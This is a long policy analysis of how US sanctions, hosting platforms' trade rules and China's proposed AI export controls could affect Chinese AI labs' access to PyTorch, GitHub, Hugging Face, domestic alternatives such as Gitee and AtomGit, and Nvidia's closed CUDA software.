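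Refusing code contributions from Chinese developers would do more damage, at least to chip makers, but the board cannot order it. The maintainers would decide, and many of them are bound by US law because of where they live or whom they work for. The Linux kernel's leaders removed Russian maintainers in 2024 on legal advice, and under sanctions PyTorch's core maintainers could do the same without a vote by the foundation's members.

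The US government could also informally pressure Meta and Nvidia, which employ several of the core maintainers. Both companies would have reasons to resist, since their executives have objected to harsh measures against Chinese open models, and rejecting good patches would make PyTorch worse for their own engineers. An informal request would also be hard to hide, because maintainers have to explain their decisions publicly.

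Nobody at the foundation could stop a Chinese lab from obtaining PyTorch. The core maintainers could in theory hide the repository, but that would cut off every user until someone with a recent clone published it elsewhere. Whether GitHub might block Chinese users is a separate question.

American control could therefore limit Chinese companies' role in the project, which would mainly affect chipmakers. Expelling every Chinese member from the foundation would barely affect a lab like DeepSeek.

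### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

Another open project, RISC-V, tried to escape this kind of risk by moving its legal home. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands, and anyone can design a chip that uses it without paying for a licence. The foundation in charge of it was incorporated in the US and had Chinese members, including Huawei and Alibaba. In November 2019, six months after Huawei's listing, the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, said it would move to Switzerland because members around the world were worried about political disruption. It completed the move in March 2020. The US had not restricted RISC-V at the time.

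Even after the move, several members of Congress urged the Biden administration in 2023 to act against China's use of RISC-V. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working on it with Chinese organisations. The proposal did not become a rule, but it would have applied to American engineers and companies wherever the foundation was based.

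Moving made more sense for RISC-V than it would for PyTorch. RISC-V's foundation develops specifications that chip companies implement in their own designs. Members' working groups draft these specifications, so a company that lost its membership could no longer help draft them. PyTorch's main product is code that its developers write and review in public, and companies can contribute without being members.

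If the US Treasury sanctioned Huawei, a Swiss PyTorch Foundation could have more freedom to keep the company as a member and let it use the trademark, although the foundation's American staff and board members would still have to avoid dealing with Huawei. The PyTorch board could not move the foundation to Switzerland alone, because the Linux Foundation would have to agree to amend the charter and give up the trademarks. The move also would not change who reviews the code. As long as most core maintainers work for Meta, Nvidia and other American companies, US law would apply to the people whose approval Chinese engineers need.

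## Access to GitHub and Hugging Face

PyTorch's maintainers and board members could hardly stop a Chinese lab from downloading the code. The companies that host the code could do more, because they can close a lab's accounts within minutes. GitHub and Hugging Face are American and must obey US sanctions. The Chinese government also controls whether people in China can reach their websites, and so far it has restricted Chinese labs' access more than the US government has.

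### Whom GitHub shuts out

GitHub restricts some users based on location and others based on identity. Its trade-control policy lists Crimea, the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, Cuba, Iran and North Korea as sanctioned, but not mainland China. Developers in Cuba can still use most of the service, and a licence from OFAC lets GitHub offer all of it in Iran. Developers in North Korea have no access.

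People in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk can still use public GitHub repositories on free accounts for personal communication, but not for business. They cannot use private repositories or any paid services. If an organisation there has a paid account, GitHub turns its public repositories into read-only archives, which it does not do to organisations with free accounts.

These users also cannot download or delete what is already in their private repositories. GitHub says that, as it understands the law, certain kinds of restriction prohibit it from allowing this. Individuals with free accounts can get their code back by making the repository public, but they cannot reverse that choice. A lab with an unreleased training system in a private repository would not have this option and would be unlikely to want it.

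GitHub flags the accounts of people and organisations on the SDN List, wherever they are, and removes their access to every feature, including public repositories. Nobody else may use GitHub on their behalf. If the US restricted China as a whole in the way it restricts Crimea, Chinese labs could still use public repositories on GitHub unless they were on the SDN List.

GitHub uses internet addresses and payment history to work out where users are, and says it does not consider nationality. A Chinese engineer who visited Crimea could therefore lose some access until the trip ended, while a Crimean living in Shanghai should not be affected. Users whom GitHub flags by mistake can appeal.

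GitHub's policy for its website does not mention the Entity List. It does refer to "other denied or blocked parties", which a cautious lawyer might read as covering listed companies. In practice, American hosts have not excluded them. Z.ai, for example, is on the Entity List and still publishes its GLM models on Hugging Face. However, GitHub would need a licence to supply a listed company with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that customers install on their own machines, because it is closed commercial software subject to the EAR.

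### The rules at other hosts

Hugging Face's rules are much vaguer than GitHub's. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) require users to comply with American export controls and sanctions, but name no countries and do not promise to keep public repositories open. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, had recorded no change to Hugging Face's by October 2026. Hugging Face may end anyone's access at any time without giving a reason, and may suspend its services if a change in the law restricts them. After closing an account, it tries to delete the account's repositories within 90 days, but leaves copies other users have made.

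PyPI, the main index of Python packages, bars anyone who is on the SDN List or works on behalf of someone who is. The Python Software Foundation's *Python Package Index (PyPI) Terms of Service* (2025) also bar people under similar "denied party" bans, and let the foundation admit users from sanctioned countries when the US government authorises it. The terms permit third parties to mirror packages, which gives Tsinghua University's mirror a sound legal basis. A lab barred from PyPI could still install packages from that mirror.

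Docker Hub is the strictest of the four. It distributes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so engineers can start an identical setup on hundreds of machines. Docker (2026) bars companies on the Entity List as well as the SDN List, and applies its terms even to people who download images without an account. Read literally, the terms prohibit Huawei and Cambricon from downloading public images that the export rules would let them have. The restriction took effect in August 2020, according to Programmer DD's *What Docker's New Terms of Service Mean for Export Controls*.

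Docker would struggle to enforce the clause against anonymous users, since it can see their internet addresses but usually not their employers. The terms also do not cover Docker Engine, the open-source program that runs the images, so a listed company could build its own images from public code and store them on its own server.

| Host | Company on the SDN List | Company on the Entity List | User in Crimea |
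|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Loses all features | Not named in the policy | Keeps free public repositories |
| Hugging Face | Must comply with US sanctions; no specific rule | Not named | No specific rule |
| PyPI | Barred | Not named; "denied party" might cover it | May be admitted if the US authorises it |
| Docker Hub | Barred | Barred | Barred |

### Iran, Syria and Crimea

In 2019 GitHub closed private repositories to developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea but let them keep using public ones and contributing to other people's projects. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions*, published in Chinese and English, contrasted this approach with that of firms that block sanctioned countries entirely. GitHub promised to lobby American regulators for more access for these developers.

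The lobbying worked for Iran, where the later OFAC licence covers free and paid accounts for individuals and organisations. An Iranian university can now set up an account for its students, although payment companies may still refuse its money. OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026) explains that the president ended the general sanctions on Syria in June 2025, which benefited Syrian developers. GitHub's rules for its website no longer list Syria as a sanctioned place. Developers in Crimea are still waiting for similar relief.

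These cases are fairly reassuring about access to PyTorch, because GitHub kept public code available even under some of the broadest US sanctions. They are less reassuring for a company that keeps its own work on GitHub, because GitHub needed the Treasury's permission to restore Iranian developers' access.

### The suspensions of 2022

On 6 April 2022 the US Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank, and Alfa-Bank, its largest private one. The Treasury also listed 42 Sberbank subsidiaries and six Alfa-Bank subsidiaries, according to Willkie's *US issues new Russia-related sanctions, general licenses and a new EO* (2022). About a week later GitHub began disabling accounts, and then removed those of Sberbank Technology, Sberbank AI Lab and Alfa-Bank's laboratory, according to Vumetric's *GitHub suspends accounts of Russian devs at sanctioned companies*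 (2022).

Sberbank AI Lab is the closest precedent for how GitHub might treat a sanctioned Chinese AI lab. Game World Observer reported that organisations kept access to their repositories for a couple of hours after GitHub blocked them, while GitHub closed personal accounts at once. That is enough time to clone a lab's code if someone is ready to do it, but probably not enough to plan a move.

GitHub also suspended dozens of individuals, including some who had left the sanctioned companies and some whose accounts contained nothing from those companies. This seems inconsistent with GitHub's stated aim of restricting people no more than the law requires, though a host under strict liability has reason to be cautious.

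The suspensions also damaged other people's projects. Squires (2022), a programmer, found that pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), bug reports and review comments by the suspended Russians had disappeared. Their code was still in the git history, but the discussions explaining it were gone. Squires argued that GitHub should have frozen the accounts and left their contributions in place. On 21 April he reported that GitHub had restored the missing material.

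In May 2024, Docker Hub stopped working for users in Russia without notice, The Record reported. Blocked users saw a message citing American export rules and listing Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and Crimea, but not Russia itself. The block may have been deliberate or a mistake.

### Unexplained failures in Russia in 2026

GitHub has been hard to reach from Russia several times in 2026, and nobody has established why. On 5 May, 16% of connections failed, according to Открытые системы's *В Госдуме обвинили GitHub в дискриминации пользователей из России* (2026). The Russian internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, denied restricting the site. Anton Gorelkin, deputy chairman of the information policy committee in the lower house of parliament, concluded that GitHub must be deliberately discriminating against Russians and urged developers to move their projects to Russian hosts.

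A larger failure followed on 14 July. CNews' *В России внезапно перестал работать GitHub* (2026) reported complaints from 33 cities, nearly all about being unable to open the site. GitHub's status page showed only a problem with Codespaces, its online programming environment. Google's search engine and Apple's services failed for some Russians at the same time. Roskomnadzor again denied involvement, and Фещук (2026), in *В Роскомнадзоре прокомментировали сбои в работе GitHub, Google и Applе*, reported 602 complaints about GitHub.

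Gorelkin's conclusion does not follow from the regulator's denial, because the denial could be false or the fault could lie in a network between the two countries. GitHub worked normally through a VPN, according to Infox.ru's *У россиян перестали без VPN открываться GitHub и Google-поисковик* (2026). A VPN hides where a user is, so this result fits either GitHub blocking Russian addresses or interference inside Russia. The simultaneous trouble at Google and Apple makes interference inside Russia more likely, since otherwise three American companies would have had to block Russian users on the same morning without announcing it. GitHub also does not list Russia among its sanctioned places.

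The most recent failure, on 8 November, is even harder to interpret. Many users saw an error meaning that one server had waited too long for another. Компьютерра's *Российские пользователи сообщили о массовых проблемах с GitHub* (2026) noted that this error alone could not reveal the cause. GitHub had also had technical trouble two days earlier. None of these incidents is good evidence that the US cut Russia off.

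### China's block on Hugging Face

It is clearer who blocked Hugging Face in China. The company had been trying to win Chinese users. It opened an account on the messaging app WeChat in November 2022, started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023 and appointed someone to lead its work in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC*.

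The block on Hugging Face began on 7 May 2023, according to measurements reported by Rest of World (2024) from GFWeb, a system that university researchers built to track which sites China's national firewall blocks. The date fits ChinaTalk's account of a user complaining on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, on 8 May that they could not open Hugging Face. Service returned soon afterwards but had stopped again by 12 September. Hugging Face confirmed the problem in October. A spokesperson told Matsakis that the company could do little about government regulations (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, 2023).

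Censors also removed criticism of the block, including a Beijing engineer's answer on Zhihu that had about 1,000 votes when it disappeared in mid-October. More recently, users in the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China* reported losing access to Spaces, where developers post working demonstrations of their models. Spaces had its own web address and had stayed open longer than the main site. This account relies on users' reports, without formal measurement.

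Many Chinese developers get around the block by downloading from hf-mirror, an unofficial copy of Hugging Face that people in China can reach. Changing one setting in Hugging Face's download tool makes it fetch files from the mirror. ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, also carries many of the same models. A lab with an office or a rented server abroad can download files there and send them home over its own connection.

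Uploading is harder, because a mirror copies files from the original site but not back to it. To publish on Hugging Face itself, a lab has to connect through a VPN or an approved international line, or upload from a machine outside China. The large labs evidently manage this, since they routinely publish their models there. The inconvenience is greater for students and small companies.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argued in 2023 that the block deserved far more attention and would help keep China behind in generative AI, partly by cutting developers off from good datasets. Three years later his forecast looks too pessimistic, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the best American models in several areas. The block must have slowed Chinese developers, but it did not stop the leading labs. It also gave them practice working without direct access to an American host, practice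 they would need if Washington imposed restrictions.

A VPN can get around China's firewall, which blocks connections made from inside the country. But a lab under US sanctions would still be sanctioned if it used one, because sanctions apply to a person or company regardless of where its traffic appears to come from.

China's firewall also blocked GitHub for a few days in January 2013, but the censors lifted the block after developers protested, and the site is now open to Chinese users. In April 2025, GitHub itself blocked visitors from China who were not logged in, showing them a message that access to the site was restricted. Logged-in users were unaffected. GitHub blamed a configuration change with unintended effects and reversed it in less than a day. The incident showed that GitHub could block anonymous Chinese visitors with a small technical change, but nothing suggests that a government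 had asked for the block.

### If Moonshot lost its accounts

In July 2026, officials discussed putting Chinese labs on the Treasury's SDN List. If Moonshot were listed, GitHub would flag the company's accounts and probably those of its engineers, and Hugging Face would very likely close Moonshot's page.

| What Moonshot uses | What survives | What it would have to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code on GitHub | Full history in every engineer's clone | A new public home |
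| Bug reports and code reviews | Only what it had exported | A new tracker; old discussions might be lost |
| Automated tests | The test code and instructions, stored with the project | The service and machines that run them |
| PyTorch and other public code | Existing clones, mirrors and other people's copies | Nothing, apart from some download settings |
| Python packages | Local copies and the Tsinghua mirror | Nothing, if it already uses the mirror |
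| Model weights | Its own servers, ModelScope and users' copies | A main download page for foreign users |
| Engineers' accounts | Their names in the git history | Identities and permissions on a new host |

Moonshot could replace most of GitHub's functions with GitLab, a rival program that a company can run on its own servers. GitLab is also American, but its *Trade Compliance* states that the free Community Edition is publicly available and therefore not subject to the EAR. GitLab does not provide its paid Enterprise Edition to companies on the Entity List or the SDN List. The Community Edition includes a bug tracker, code review and automated testing, so Moonshot's engineers could do much the same work immediately after moving.

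Moving a project from GitHub to GitLab would take time, because GitHub's instructions for running tests do not work on GitLab and engineers would have to rewrite them. Tests of AI software also need machines with suitable chips, though a lab that trains models already has plenty. Many build scripts fetch code directly from GitHub, and engineers would have to redirect each one to a copy. A lab could probably restore its internal work within days if it kept private mirrors of everything it depended on. If it had not exported its bug reports from GitHub, it could lose years of explanations of why its code was written as it was.

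GitHub lets people clone public code without an account, so Moonshot's engineers might still be technically able to download PyTorch directly. GitHub's policy would forbid this, and a careful company would use a mirror instead. The engineers could check the mirror's copy using its commit identifiers.

Moving their code to another host would not restore Chinese AI developers' place in other people's projects on GitHub. Without a GitHub account, a Moonshot engineer could not report a bug in PyTorch or vLLM there, or answer a reviewer's question. The engineer could post a fix on a new site run by Moonshot, but maintainers might not notice it, and under sanctions American maintainers would be wary of discussing it.

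### What leaving Hugging Face would cost abroad

Chinese models made up 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025. China blocks the site, so this share mostly reflects use abroad, although mirrors and VPNs will have added some Chinese users. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new adapted models on the site that month were based on Chinese models.

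Adapted models are a better measure than downloads of what a lab would lose. A download can come from a person who tries a model once, or from an automatic test that fetches the same file every night. Someone who adapts a model and publishes the result has spent time on it, and others may build on that work. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a US government finding that adaptations of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face outnumbered adaptations of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's models combined.

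Closing Moonshot's page would not remove copies that others had already made. Hugging Face requires users to grant each other a permanent licence to whatever they post publicly, and labs add their own licences. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. A company in Brazil that had already downloaded such a model could keep running it indefinitely. Copies and adaptations on other users' pages could also stay up, unless Hugging Face decided that sanctions required it to remove them.

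A lab that lost access to Hugging Face would have more trouble distributing its next model. Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face automatically when a developer types its name, and a model stored elsewhere needs extra steps. Developers in Europe or India could download it from ModelScope, but fewer would come across it. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, labs also publish weights to earn credibility with researchers worldwide. That would be harder on a site that few foreigners visit. Nobody has measured how many users would follow a lab to another host, because no major Chinese lab has had to leave.

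Removal from Hugging Face would barely affect a lab's customers in China, since most of them already have to get models elsewhere. DeepSeek or Moonshot would lose a good deal of its foreign audience but little of its ability to train models. Hugging Face would lose about a sixth of its downloads, based on 2025 figures, if it had to remove every Chinese developer. It therefore has a strong reason to oppose broad restrictions and to interpret narrow ones as narrowly as it safely can.

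## Gitee, OpenAtom and the other Chinese alternatives

A Chinese lab that lost its GitHub and Hugging Face accounts would most likely move its work to domestic hosts. Gitee and AtomGit host code, ModelScope hosts models, and the OpenAtom Foundation oversees open-source projects, much as the Linux Foundation does in the US. These hosts work well for storing copies of foreign software, and several large Chinese projects do all their daily work on them. But they are poorly suited to attracting foreign developers, and the Chinese government's rules on hosting and publishing may make that harder.

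### Gitee and its new rival

The developer community OSChina started Gitee in 2013. According to Borak's *China pins its hopes on Gitee as an open source alternative*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) chose Gitee in July 2020 to build an independent code-hosting platform for China, with help from ten organisations including Huawei.

China Policy put Gitee at around 14 million users in mid-2026, against 150 million for GitHub. OSCHINA's undated *About us* page gives a similar number for Gitee, over 13.5 million members, and 36 million projects. China Policy's GitHub figure is probably a year older, since the Open Source Initiative published a count of just over 150 million developers for July 2025. ALGERIATECH's *Open Source in 2026* (2025) puts GitHub at about 180 million users and 630 million repositories by the end of 2025. GitHub gained 36 million developers that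 year, more than twice Gitee's total membership.

Gitee and GitHub are closer in size inside China. *OSS Data Analytics*, the statistical part of an annual report on Chinese open source, estimates that 9.4 million Chinese developers had GitHub accounts in 2024, apparently by scaling up from the few users who state their location. Without Taiwan and Hong Kong, the total is about 8.2 million, so Gitee may have more accounts in mainland China than GitHub does.

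But many of those accounts are probably idle. Jiang reported in *China tops India, US and EU with growing pool of open-source developers* that China had more than 2.2 million active open-source developers in 2024. Even if all of them used Gitee, they would make up only about a sixth of its members. *OSS Data Analytics* also compared the 30,000 most active repositories on each site and found far more activity on GitHub. On Gitee, 75.6% of the activity was review comments, mainly because of the site's automated checks. The report treats this figure as a sign that Gitee's developers care about code quality, but automated comments are weak evidence of that.

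Some of the best-known Chinese projects left Gitee despite the ministry's backing. In September 2023 Huawei Cloud and CSDN, a large developer community, launched a competing host called GitCode. The database project openGauss switched to it in April 2025. The OpenHarmony project, which develops the operating system on which Huawei builds HarmonyOS for its phones, confirmed in September 2025 that it had moved completely. This is according to a technical note from the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source organisation.

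GitCode began merging with AtomGit, the OpenAtom Foundation's code host, on 28 October 2025, according to GitCode's *About Us*. The combined platform's backers include Alibaba Cloud and an institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). The three projects that left Gitee, including the server operating system openEuler, all began at Huawei, so their departure may have had more to do with Huawei's stake in GitCode than with any fault in Gitee.

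### OpenAtom's role in standards and purchasing

The OpenAtom Foundation opened in Beijing in June 2020 with MIIT's support. Its founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The foundation lists more than 50 projects that have graduated or are in incubation, and more than 70 that have passed its technical review. OpenHarmony and openEuler are the most prominent.

Like the Linux Foundation, OpenAtom gives a project a home outside the company that wrote it. According to China Policy, most Chinese open-source projects depend on a single firm, such as Huawei or Baidu, to build and maintain them, and large customers worry about relying on one supplier. Moving a project to a foundation partly eases this worry.

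OpenAtom is much closer to the state, though. Xie Shaofeng, its chair since March 2026, spent two decades at MIIT and was its chief engineer. The foundation has seats on national standards committees and is working with Alibaba Cloud, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Electronics Standardisation Institute on a draft standard for sites that host open models. Incubation at OpenAtom makes a project easier for the institute to write into a standard, which in turn makes it easier for state-owned companies to buy.

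This would help a Chinese fork of PyTorch, because state buyers could provide steady income to pay its maintainers, but it would do little to attract foreign developers. openEuler's contributors sign an agreement that licenses their work to OpenAtom, so an engineer at an American company would be signing a contract with a Beijing foundation that has close ties to a ministry. If the US Treasury put OpenAtom on the SDN List, Americans could no longer sign the agreement.

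### openEuler's success at home

openEuler is the best example of a Chinese foundation project that has won its home market. It accounted for 57.3% of new server operating systems installed in China in 2025, up from 50.2% in 2024, according to China Policy. These are shares of new installations, so openEuler's share of all the servers now running in China could be quite different.

openEuler is a version of Linux. Its developers combine the Linux kernel with many other open-source programs, test that they work together, and publish the result under a permissive Chinese licence called Mulan. They have replaced other suppliers' versions of Linux but still depend on the international Linux project for the kernel. China Policy notes that this dependence is why the Chinese government wants to protect Linux's international position.

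The AI equivalent of openEuler would be a Chinese edition of PyTorch that stays close to upstream, like the one Alibaba Cloud maintains. A company that switches Linux distributions can usually keep most of its programs, but a lab that switches to a wholly separate framework, such as MindSpore, has to convert its model code and retrain its engineers. openEuler's market share is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies can package and support an open-source project at scale, but weak evidence that they could get users to abandon PyTorch.

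### Storing code, running projects and attracting foreigners

Copying GitHub projects is the easiest job for a Chinese host. GitCode keeps copies of more than 2 million, updates them around the clock, and says they include all the projects with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. This is only about 0.3% of GitHub's repositories, but most of the rest have few users. The copies should include PyTorch and Megatron-LM, but might not include a small library that one of them needs.

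ModelScope's smaller catalogue is less of a disadvantage than its size alone would imply. It holds around 170,000 models, while Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. But *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers the models on which developers build most of their work, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, with a list of only about 1,500. ModelScope could host all of these and still have less than a tenth of Hugging Face's total.

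Running an open-source project takes more than code storage, as openGauss's move from Gitee to GitCode shows. The project's council decided on the move, and its infrastructure team planned to make the switch on 26 April 2025. Developers would then propose changes, report bugs and review code on GitCode, while the Gitee repository would stay online as a read-only copy. Over the next two weeks, the team also planned to add a notification service, set up its own server for installation packages, and repair the program that assigns each proposed change to the right group of maintainers.

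The openGauss move suggests that Chinese hosts can support a serious project, but openGauss had advantages that a lab under sanctions would lack. It chose when to move, and its old host kept working. GitHub, by contrast, closed the personal accounts of sanctioned Russian developers at once.

Foreign developers have had trouble with Chinese code hosts even without sanctions. *OpenHarmony Mirror*, from the Eclipse Foundation's Oniro project, which builds on OpenHarmony, describes a copy of OpenHarmony on GitHub that the project updates daily. Developers outside China had experienced dropped connections and slow downloads when using the original. Changes are copied only from the Chinese site to GitHub, so developers still have to use the Chinese site to contribute to OpenHarmony. The copy has also been incomplete, because at least one repository contains files larger than the 2-gigabyte limit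 on Eclipse's GitHub plan.

GitCode promotes its Chinese-language documentation and support as solving language and time-zone problems for Chinese users. Developers in Berlin or Bangalore face those same problems when they use GitCode.

| Alternative | Storing copies | Running a project day to day | Attracting foreign contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitee | Good | Good, though large projects have left | Poor |
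| AtomGit, with GitCode | Very good for popular code | Good; openEuler and OpenHarmony work there | Poor; Eclipse needed its own copy |
| ModelScope | Good for well-known models, patchy for others | Good for releasing models; labs write code elsewhere | Weak; few foreigners look there |
| OpenAtom Foundation | Depends on AtomGit | Good for projects with a large company behind them | Weak; closely tied to the state |

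### Reviews and identity checks

Some of the obstacles come from the Chinese authorities. In May 2022 Gitee suddenly hid the public repositories of thousands of developers and announced that its staff would review open-source code before publication. The company wrote that it had no choice, according to MIT Technology Review, and many people assumed that the government had ordered the reviews. Developers who can publish on GitHub within a minute have little reason to wait for a review on Gitee.

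Hosts also have to police their users. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, regularly runs enforcement campaigns against unwanted online content and has extended them to open-source communities. China Policy reports that hosts can face penalties if they do not verify users' identities, lack emergency procedures, or are slow to remove problematic datasets and models. Foreigners may struggle to prove their identity to a Chinese site, and may not want to hand over the documents.

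Under rules from August 2023, developers who turn a model into a public service that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before the service opens. By the end of 2025 the regulator had accepted filings for 748 generative AI services and registered another 435 applications. The rules apply to services, so a lab that only publishes weights has less to do. But many small developers want to publish weights and run a service, and China Policy expects the costs to fall hardest on them.

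In June 2025, Fu Hongyu, director of the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, argued against applying rules for closed models to open ones. Fu thinks outside scrutiny finds flaws faster and that regulators should divide responsibility among developers, hosts and users according to risk. Alibaba would benefit from lighter rules, since it owns ModelScope and publishes Qwen.

### The proposal to control AI exports

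On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November.

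*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises an explanation of which models the draft covers by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft lists large models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. It also restricts models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and bans the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class.

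In the commerce ministry's published answers to questions about the draft, a spokesperson said that companies would automatically get licences to release technology as open source, almost as soon as they reported it. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other companies' programs use the model remotely).

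Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3 that ranks in the world's top ten. To publish the weights on Hugging Face, it would report the release and receive an automatic licence, and anyone could then copy them. Moonshot could also let a Brazilian bank use the model over the internet without a licence. But if Moonshot kept the weights private and installed the model on the bank's own servers, that would be an export and would need an ordinary licence.

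The US Bureau of Industry and Security used the same 10²⁶ figure in its AI Diffusion Rule, but that rule left out published weights completely. Under the Chinese draft, publishing a listed technology for the first time is itself an export, even if permission is automatic. *Open and controlled* (2026), which the French open-source consultancy inno3 wrote before the draft, pointed out that China's export control law and its 2024 regulations on goods with both civilian and military uses have no exemption for public software. The October draft would add such an exemption to the technology list but leave the law and the regulations unchanged.

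One part of the proposal took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. This requirement covers licensing technology for use abroad and transferring its ownership, and each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas.

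### How the rules could drive foreigners away

Foreign users have not lost access so far. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) found little sign that ordinary users would lose it. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said the ministries had changed some of the AI items after companies raised concerns.

The greater risk is that companies lose confidence in future releases. A company that builds a product on Qwen or DeepSeek expects to upgrade to the next version, which would now need the Chinese government's permission. The ministry could replace automatic licences with case-by-case decisions if relations with the US worsened. In July 2026 officials discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A cautious foreign buyer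 could reasonably choose a slightly worse American or European open model instead. It might also hesitate to lend engineers to a Chinese project if it doubted it would have access to the project's later work.

The rules could also slow contributions in the other direction. The draft list includes AI chip design and the high-speed links that connect chips in large clusters. Huawei and Cambricon engineers contribute distributed-training code to PyTorch, and that code has to manage traffic over such links. Most of their patches are probably too general to count as listed technology, and the licence for open-source release should cover the rest. But the engineers may have to ask a company lawyer before submitting a patch. If that happens often, PyTorch's maintainers will wait longer for Chinese fixes, and Chinese firms may send fewer of them.

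Chinese officials therefore face a conflict between controlling how advanced technology leaves the country and gaining influence abroad by publishing it freely. The commerce ministry has tried to do both by making open release the easiest kind of export. Whether this works depends mostly on how officials handle the first model that worries them.

### Whether a little-used backup would hold

The Chinese government has not told developers to leave GitHub. China Policy attributes this partly to cost, because foreign communities are a free resource, and partly to influence, because contributors gain a say in how projects develop. The domestic hosts serve as a backup in case access ends. Writing in the Communist Party journal Qiushi in September 2025, Gou Husheng, who chairs a large state-owned consulting company, called control of core technology the "root" of development but warned that China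 would become a "technology island" if it closed itself off. He also acknowledged that foreign AI frameworks had given Chinese AI basic support.

Under this policy, the backups get little use. Developers who work on GitHub every day never discover which of their scripts fail on AtomGit, and the operators of a host with little traffic never learn how it copes with a sudden rush. Nobody has published a test of what would happen if American restrictions pushed millions of Chinese GitHub users onto Gitee and AtomGit in one week, but the sites might well slow down or fail for a while.

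China's own block on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a real test of the Chinese alternatives. Many developers have kept getting models through ModelScope and hf-mirror, but hf-mirror works only because its operators can still reach Hugging Face from somewhere. Neither site has replaced Hugging Face as a way for Chinese labs to reach users abroad.

A cut-off from GitHub would probably have similar results. Chinese hosts could take over the labs' own projects after some days or weeks of disruption, but PyTorch's reviewers and most of its contributors would stay on GitHub.

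## The closed software under PyTorch

Chinese hosts can store copies of PyTorch, but PyTorch cannot run on Nvidia chips without Nvidia's closed-source software. Nvidia's licence allows it to withdraw this software from an entire country, and the export exemption for published software may not cover it. The US government has several times made American companies stop supplying closed products to foreign customers. A Chinese lab that uses Nvidia chips is therefore more exposed to restrictions on Nvidia's software than to restrictions on PyTorch itself, although the copies on its own machines would keep working.

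### Which parts are closed

The CUDA toolkit contains the compiler that turns kernels into instructions for the chip, the runtime that launches them, and libraries such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices. A separate library, cuDNN, has fast versions of the operations that neural networks use most. The driver connects the chip to the operating system.

Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, keeps the toolkit in a separate archive for non-free software. Debian notes that Nvidia supplies the programs without source code and allows no changes to them.

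The driver is partly open. According to its documentation, Nvidia publishes with every release the source code of the modules that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Blackwell and later chips work only with these open modules. The rest of the driver, which programs like PyTorch use to reach the chip, is still closed.

| Nvidia software | What it does | Is the source code public? |
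|---|---|---|
| NCCL | Moves data between chips | Yes |
| Thrust | Provides common algorithms | Yes |
| Driver modules in the Linux kernel | Connect Linux to the chip | Yes |
| Rest of the driver | Loads programs onto the chip | No |
| CUDA compiler, runtime and maths libraries | Build and run kernels | No, apart from some components |
| cuDNN | Provides fast neural network operations | No |

Large labs can do without some of the closed libraries, but even DeepSeek needs Nvidia's compiler to build its own kernels and Nvidia's driver to run them.

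### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), which covers the toolkit and the driver, is much stricter than PyTorch's licence. It bans reverse engineering. Users may include certain files in their own applications, but they may not distribute the toolkit by itself. They may use the toolkit only to develop applications for systems with Nvidia chips. An older licence for cuDNN has the same bans on reverse engineering and redistribution.

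Nvidia's license for the CUDA toolkit forbids users to "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" the toolkit's output in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. A developer who has only the compiled version of a CUDA program needs a translation layer to run it on another company's chip. The layer converts the program's instructions for that chip, and the best-known one is ZLUDA, an open-source project. With the source code, a developer can instead rewrite the program for the other chip and compile it with that chip's tools.

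Tom's Hardware reported that the agreement installed with CUDA 11.6 and later included the clause, but those installed with 11.4 and 11.5 did not. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms* dates the ban to 2021. Tom's Hardware suggested the likely targets were ZLUDA, which Intel and AMD had both worked on, and some Chinese chip makers.

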